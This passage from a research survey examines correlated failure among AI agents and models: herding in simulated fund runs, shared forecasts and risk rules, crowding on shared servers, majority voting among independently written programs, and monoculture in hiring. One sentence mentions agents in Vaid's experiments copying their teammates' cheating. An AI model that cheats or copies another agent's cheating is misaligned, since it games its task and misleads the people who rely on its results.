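| 10 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 0.79 |

Staying is better only if fewer than 20 others leave, so everyone stays if they expect the others to stay and leaves if they expect the others to leave. Both outcomes are possible at any strength between 0.5 and 0.77. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

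Each language-model investor was a separate call to DeepSeek-R1, with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero. All the investors made the same choice when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong. Between those extremes, some left and some stayed because they had different beliefs about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all, some expected everyone to play safe, and some assumed each investor was equally likely to stay or leave. Anand and colleagues think tiny numerical differences between the calls were enough to start the model on different lines of reasoning.

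Giving each investor a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the fund's strength made their beliefs more alike. They all now expected the others to leave if their estimates fell below a certain threshold. In one run at a strength of 0.55, 16 investors left and 14 stayed because their estimates differed, not their reasoning.

Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, an older method in which an algorithm learns by trial and error. In one version of the game, the fund sometimes failed and paid nothing to those who stayed, but the average payoff was unchanged. The language models' behavior barely changed with this added risk. The Q-learners left far too often, even when the fund was so strong that staying was better whatever the others did.

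The cause was the way they learned. Suppose the fund's strength is 0.8 and nobody else leaves, so staying pays 1.6 on average. Each time the fund fails, a learner cuts its estimate of the value of staying by 10%. Five failures in a row reduce the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1 for leaving. The learner then leaves, and because it experiments less as training goes on, it may never correct the estimate. Its departure also lowers the payoff for those who stay. When failed funds paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the learners no longer left where staying was clearly better.

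Sharing a model therefore did not guarantee that investors would make the same decision, whereas Q-learners that each learned from their own results ended up leaving together. This result probably differs from that of Ross and colleagues' market mostly because of the prompts. Ross and colleagues gave every agent false comments about which way to trade, while Anand and colleagues gave no hint about what the other investors would do. A news story about investors leaving the fund might have caused a run, but the experiment did not include such a story. It also used only one language model, and each investor decided once, without seeing anyone else leave.

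Agents that can see others' choices may still not copy them. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment in which language models took the place of finance professionals who had private information about an asset. The models followed their own information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. When told to maximise profit, the models copied others somewhat more, including in some cases where copying was not profitable.

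None of these experiments took place in a real market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that had measured herding in the agents' live trading.

### Similar forecasts and similar rules

McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, asked eight language models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to predict the prices of nine companies' shares and two index funds over periods from a day to a year. The average correlation between predictions was positive for every pair of models, and was as low as 0.27 for Claude and Mistral. The median correlation for GPT and DeepSeek was 1.0. McClellan concludes that if one model gives a signal to buy, most of the others probably will too.

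The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Each prompt included the share's previous price, and McClellan's formula correlates the predicted prices, not the predicted changes. Suppose a share's previous price varies between test dates with a standard deviation of $10, and two models each add an unrelated guess about the change, with a standard deviation of $2. Their predictions have a correlation of 100/104, or 0.96, even if the models disagree half the time about whether the price will rise. Each share also had only five test dates per period, so a correlation below about 0.88 would not be statistically significant.

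McClellan also reports that the median covariance of predicted returns was positive for every pair. This is better evidence that the models agreed on direction, but covariance does not measure how strongly they agreed. The study did not check whether the predictions were right, and the models did not trade on them.

Two agents with different forecasts can still sell at the same moment if they manage risk in the same way. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, distinguish three ways in which trading agents can overlap: in how they represent the market internally, in their forecasts, and in the rules that turn a forecast into a position. Leaving out trading costs, the rule in their model is

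position = forecast return / (risk aversion × σ²)

where σ is the market's recent volatility. If volatility doubles, an agent cuts its position to a quarter, even if its forecast has not changed. Many agents with this rule would build up large positions while the market was calm and sell together after a shock. Their sales would make prices more volatile, which would lead to more sales. The rule acts like a margin call, but without a lender.

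Qiu and Han expect similar internal representations to be more dangerous than similar rules, because agents could disagree in normal times and still share blind spots in a crisis. Their draft describes experiments to test this but reports no results.

Another simulation suggests that trading rules matter more than shared opinions. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models AI advisers that manage clients' savings across 20 shares. Some sell when volatility rises, and some halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%. The largest market-wide falls caused by their trading were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days. The falls were no larger when more clients depended on a single model provider. Shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, which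 crowded particular shares without pulling down the whole market.

The set-up partly explains this result. The advisers' opinions are random numbers with a chosen correlation, not answers from language models, and they normally shift a portfolio only slightly from the client's standard mix. A false story that persuaded every adviser to sell everything could have a much larger effect. But rules like these have caused trouble before. In October 1987, investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares with formulas that called for selling as prices fell, and a few institutions did much of the selling when the market crashed.

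### Feedback outside finance

AI agents outside finance can affect each other by competing for the same computers. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents crowded onto the same service even though all their information was correct. Suppose 100 agents learn that service A has room for 60 jobs and service B for 40, and each has a 90% chance of choosing A. About 90 will try A, so about 30 jobs will fail while about 30 places on B stay empty. In the experiments, groups completed more jobs when their agents received different numbers in their prompts than when all the agents received the same number.

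Individually reasonable requests can also add up to more than a shared system can handle. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case with five agents on one server. Making the agents more capable will not necessarily help. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that it can make the group do worse when agents compete for a limited resource.

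Examples from other uses are mostly hypothetical. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how agents that trade electricity for households could herd, with some buying on a signal and others following the rising price. Ross and colleagues suggest that in medical billing, hospitals' agents might learn to describe treatments in ways that earn higher payments. Insurers' agents might respond by rejecting more claims, and each side would then adapt to the other. They have no data on whether this happens.

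These cases differ in how closely they resemble the leverage and forced selling that made crowded trades so costly:

| Use of AI | What one agent's action changes for others | Closest equivalent of leverage | Closest equivalent of forced selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading shares | The price | Borrowing | Margin calls and automatic risk rules |
| Withdrawing from a fund | The assets left for those who stay | Assets that the fund can sell only at a loss | None, though fear of others leaving can have the same effect |
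| Sharing a server | The capacity left | Running the server almost full | Automatic repeats of failed requests |
| Trading electricity | The price of power | Little spare generating capacity | Demand that cannot wait |
| Medical billing | How the other side treats the next claim | None | None |
| Reading invoices | Nothing | None | None |

Congestion is usually less dangerous than forced selling, because a full server gives agents a reason to wait or go elsewhere, while a falling price makes an indebted fund sell more. The exception is software that immediately retries every failed request, which adds load to a server that is already overloaded. Medical billing has feedback but nothing that forces either side to act quickly, so people would have more time to notice and intervene.

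The agents that copied their teammates' cheating in Vaid's experiments had no equivalent of leverage or forced selling either, since nothing compelled them to copy.

Invoice reading has no feedback, so the total loss is the sum of the separate overpayments. Feedback depends on what an agent is allowed to do, not on the industry it works in. If the five invoice products can also stop paying a supplier in advance, each one that stops gives the others more reason to stop. The supplier is then in much the same position as the fund in Anand and colleagues' game, and it could fail even if it was sound at the start.

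## Does using several different models reduce the risk?

A firm worried about making the same mistakes as everyone else can buy a second product built on a different model. Experience with the voting programs described earlier suggests that different versions will not fail independently, but that voting can still prevent many failures.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases before entering the experiment. Each program then ran on a million random cases.

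Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and on two cases eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry and computer arithmetic, not the written specification, which had already been corrected after an earlier experiment.

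Ron and colleagues tested the 48 AI-written programs in a repeat of this experiment forty years later. Coding agents using 23 models and three programming languages made 69 attempts at the same specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 trial cases. In the million-case test, 27 of the 48 never failed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, nearly four times as many as expected if they failed independently.

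Nearly all of those joint failures came from one mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions checked the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 would contain them all. The published counts imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 cases and that two others both failed on the remaining ten. Those ten failures probably came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle, which caused programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro to fail.

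A hard geometry problem caused far more failures than unclear wording did. Changing the programming language did not help, as programs in Pascal, Python and Rust all contained the circle mistake. The experiment does not show whether the models learned the mistake from the same source or made it independently because the geometry is hard.

### Failing to be independent and failing to help

Supporters of voting programs criticized the 1986 result. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether the versions' failures were statistically independent. They had never said that voting does not work, and their own figures show that it does.

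The table uses the failure counts in each paper to compare the failure rate of a single program with the average rate for three programs picked at random from the 27. A group of three fails when at least two of its programs are wrong.

| Average failures per million cases | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 387 |
| Three programs voting | 37 | 131 |
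| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | 1 | 0.3 |
| Share of the possible reduction achieved | 95% | 66% |

Groups of three of the students' programs failed more than 30 times as often as groups of independent programs would have, but voting still removed 95% of the failures. This result would please someone who only wants fewer mistakes but alarm someone who needs to certify a flight-control system to one failure in a million.

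The averages for the AI-written programs make voting look more effective than it was. About 68% of the trios never failed, but nearly all the rest failed 419 times each, because at least two of their three programs had the circle mistake. A buyer choosing three programs at random would have had almost a one in three chance of getting no protection against that mistake. One program also skews the averages in favor of voting, because it failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average program would have failed 173 times, and the average trio still more than 100 times.

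### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test in which twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and let the others vote in groups of three or five. A solution counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every remaining test. To judge how much the voting helped, they calculated

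effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

where R_single is the average reliability of the group's members, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is what the vote would achieve if their failures were independent. A value of 1 means that voting achieved everything independence would allow.

| Solutions in the group | Three solutions | Five solutions |
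|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models mattered most, and rewording the prompt made almost no difference. But overall reliability rose only from 88% with one solution to 91% with five. If the solutions had failed independently, it would have reached roughly 95%. No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was 98% reliable on its own and 97% reliable when a vote combined its solutions with GPT-4.1-mini's.

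The effectiveness figures probably make the models look more alike than they are. The independent baseline assumes all tests of the same problem are equally hard, so even unrelated programs would score below 1. The gap between groups from one model and groups from several is more trustworthy, because both were run on the same tests. The study also left out the largest models of its time, and contest problems are much tidier than most real software.

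The benefit depends heavily on which models are paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the least correlated pair and reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three solutions and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, voting among five solutions made the results worse.

Buyers can't choose a good pair by brand alone. In the trading tests described earlier, sharing a provider had no significant effect on how similar two models were, and Kohli's nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Even comparing test results can mislead. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 partly correct solutions to one problem and found 16 different patterns of failure, most of which came from the same flawed approach. Two invoice products that fail on different test invoices might likewise share a weakness that more tests would expose.

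### Why firms choose the same model

Firms may not choose different models, even if doing so would reduce the risk at least somewhat. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why. In its theoretical model, two firms take turns in random order to hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

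Suppose only one candidate is any good. A firm's own evaluator ranks that person first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%, out of three candidates. The algorithm does so 55%, 25% and 20% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 41.3% | 39.6% |
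| This firm uses the algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. But when both firms use it, each has a 40.0% chance, compared with 41.3% if neither does. The firm that hires second gets the runner-up from a ranking that may already have misjudged the best candidate, whereas its own evaluator would have given a fresh opinion.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. Ordinary errors are enough to produce the result, even without an outage or faulty update.

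The loss in the example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on how large it can get. When the model is extended to any number of firms and sources of advice, firms choosing freely will together hire people worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement.

To see why, consider the people the firms would hire under the best arrangement. If at least half of their value has gone to firms that hired earlier, the total value hired is at least half of the best possible. If not, more than half of their value is still available, and the firms could get at least that much on average if each switched to the source it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be getting at least that much on average.

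The proof assumes that every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without that assumption, the loss has no limit. Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer "rather reassuring", but losing up to half of the possible value would be a very bad outcome, and the model leaves out sudden faults that affect every user of the algorithm.

Firms can also share a model without strictly following its ranking. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms act strategically on its output. For example, a small firm might skip the top-ranked candidate because other firms will make that person an offer.

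### Who gains from sameness

Sharing a model hurts employers more when there are many of them, but it helps some applicants. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, assume that each employer sees an applicant's true quality plus random error. If the errors are independent, a strong applicant whom one employer underrates will probably get an offer from another. As the number of employers grows, the people who find jobs are almost exactly the best applicants, even though every employer's judgement is poor.

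If all employers use the same score, a single error shuts a strong applicant out everywhere. The number of jobs is fixed, so a shared score doesn't leave more people without work, but it changes which people go without. Those with a high score can choose among offers, so on average applicants get jobs they like better, while employers hire weaker applicants. A shared score also favours people who can submit only a few applications, because applying to more employers helps less.

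Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that both models assume independent errors, which is implausible for people as well as for algorithms. They also point out that Peng and Garg's result depends on very large errors being rare. If such errors are common, separate scores turn hiring into a lottery, because the highest scores go to whoever benefited from the largest error.

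In Hedden and Raghavan's own simulations of 1,000 candidates, a shared score that averaged all the employers' separate scores performed best. Letting each employer use its own score came a close second, and an ordinary shared score came last. Employers could therefore share a system without losing accuracy, if somebody paid to collect and combine the separate information. But they would all still depend on that system, so one faulty update could reach them all.

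### When everyone diversifies in the same way

Diversification can make institutions more alike. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that diversifying lowers each institution's risk of failure but makes it more likely that many fail together.

Suppose there are two banks and two unrelated assets. Each asset has an 8% chance of a moderate loss and a 2% chance of a severe one. A bank with all its money in one asset fails after either kind of loss. A bank with half its money in each fails only if one asset has a severe loss or both have moderate ones.

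| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Each bank has halved its own risk, but a crisis that brings down both is more than four times as likely. If such a crisis does extra damage, as Wagner assumes, full diversification is no longer best, and the best amount may be very low.

Firms that all split their work between the same two AI models would resemble the diversified banks, since a severe fault in either model would affect every firm, though only half of its work. A firm that keeps its second model purely as a standby differs because it stops working only if both models fail. This lowers the firm's own risk without making a joint failure more likely, as long as the standby can handle every firm that needs it.

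### Training models to fail on different cases

The models discussed so far were whatever developers happened to sell. *Monoculture Robust Learning* considers whether a developer could use one dataset to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so repeating it produces a somewhat different model. For a given case, let q be the chance that a newly trained model gets it wrong. Let ρ (which here does not stand for a correlation) be the chance that two models disagree on the case if they were trained with the same random choices on different samples of data. The main theorem states that if q is below one half, and a developer trains k models on one sample with fresh random choices each time, then

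P(all k models fail on the case) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for all but a fraction √ρ of the possible samples. With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, five models would all fail at most about once in 3,000 times. For up to a tenth of samples, though, the theorem promises nothing.

A low ρ means that the answer depends much more on the random choices than on the data, so new random choices give each model another chance to be right. Achieving a low ρ takes a lot of data. Unless a developer has another reason to want answers that depend so little on the data, the paper recommends training each model on its own share of the data. The chance that all of them fail is then qᵏ.

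Neither method can make up for missing information. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is a credit note with bracketed amounts. A random training set of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance of containing no credit notes, and every model trained on such a set may misread them. With 5,000 invoices, the chance falls to 0.7%. The paper proves that some problems always have this form, and that reducing joint failure on them requires more data, however many models the developer trains.

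Vendors face the same difficulty when their products share a foundation model. Suppose each foundation model has a 10% chance of a blind spot that vendors can't remove by fine-tuning, and a product fails if and only if its model has the blind spot. Five products built on the same model would have a 10% chance of all failing, compared with 1 in 100,000 if they were built on five separately trained models.

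The theorems cover only yes-or-no classification, and the paper reports no experiments. It gives developers a target to train for, but no evidence that they could reach it with large language models.

### What one buyer can do, and what takes several

Suppose a firm runs two invoice products that each get 5% of invoices wrong, with an error correlation of 0.4. The firm pays an invoice when the products agree and has a person check it when they don't. Both products are wrong on 2.15% of invoices. In the worst case, they make the same mistake on all of these, so the second product catches 57% of the first one's errors and staff check about 6% of invoices. If the errors were independent, the second product would catch 95% of them. A single product with an error rate of 2% would let slightly fewer errors through than the correlated pair, with no second fee and no checking.

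A second model is more useful when something suddenly goes wrong. If an update made one product misread 40% of invoices, the two would disagree on at least 35%. A firm that ran the second product on only 100 invoices a day would see disagreements jump from about 6 to 35 or more and could stop paying invoices the same afternoon. This works only if the two products use different foundation models, so the firm has to ask both vendors which model they use.

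A buyer can do all of this alone, but it cannot reduce the number of other firms that depend on its main model. It also has little reason to switch to a less popular model, since much of the benefit would go to others. In the hiring example, both firms would do better if they agreed to keep their own evaluators, but each could then do better still by breaking the agreement. They would need a regulator, an insurer or a contract to make breaking it expensive.

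Standby capacity also needs coordination, because no firm can see how many others plan to switch to the same model on the same day. It is harder to judge whether developers should pool data on rare cases. If they shared their examples of bracketed credit notes, fewer models would misread them, but models trained on the same pool might share more of their remaining mistakes.
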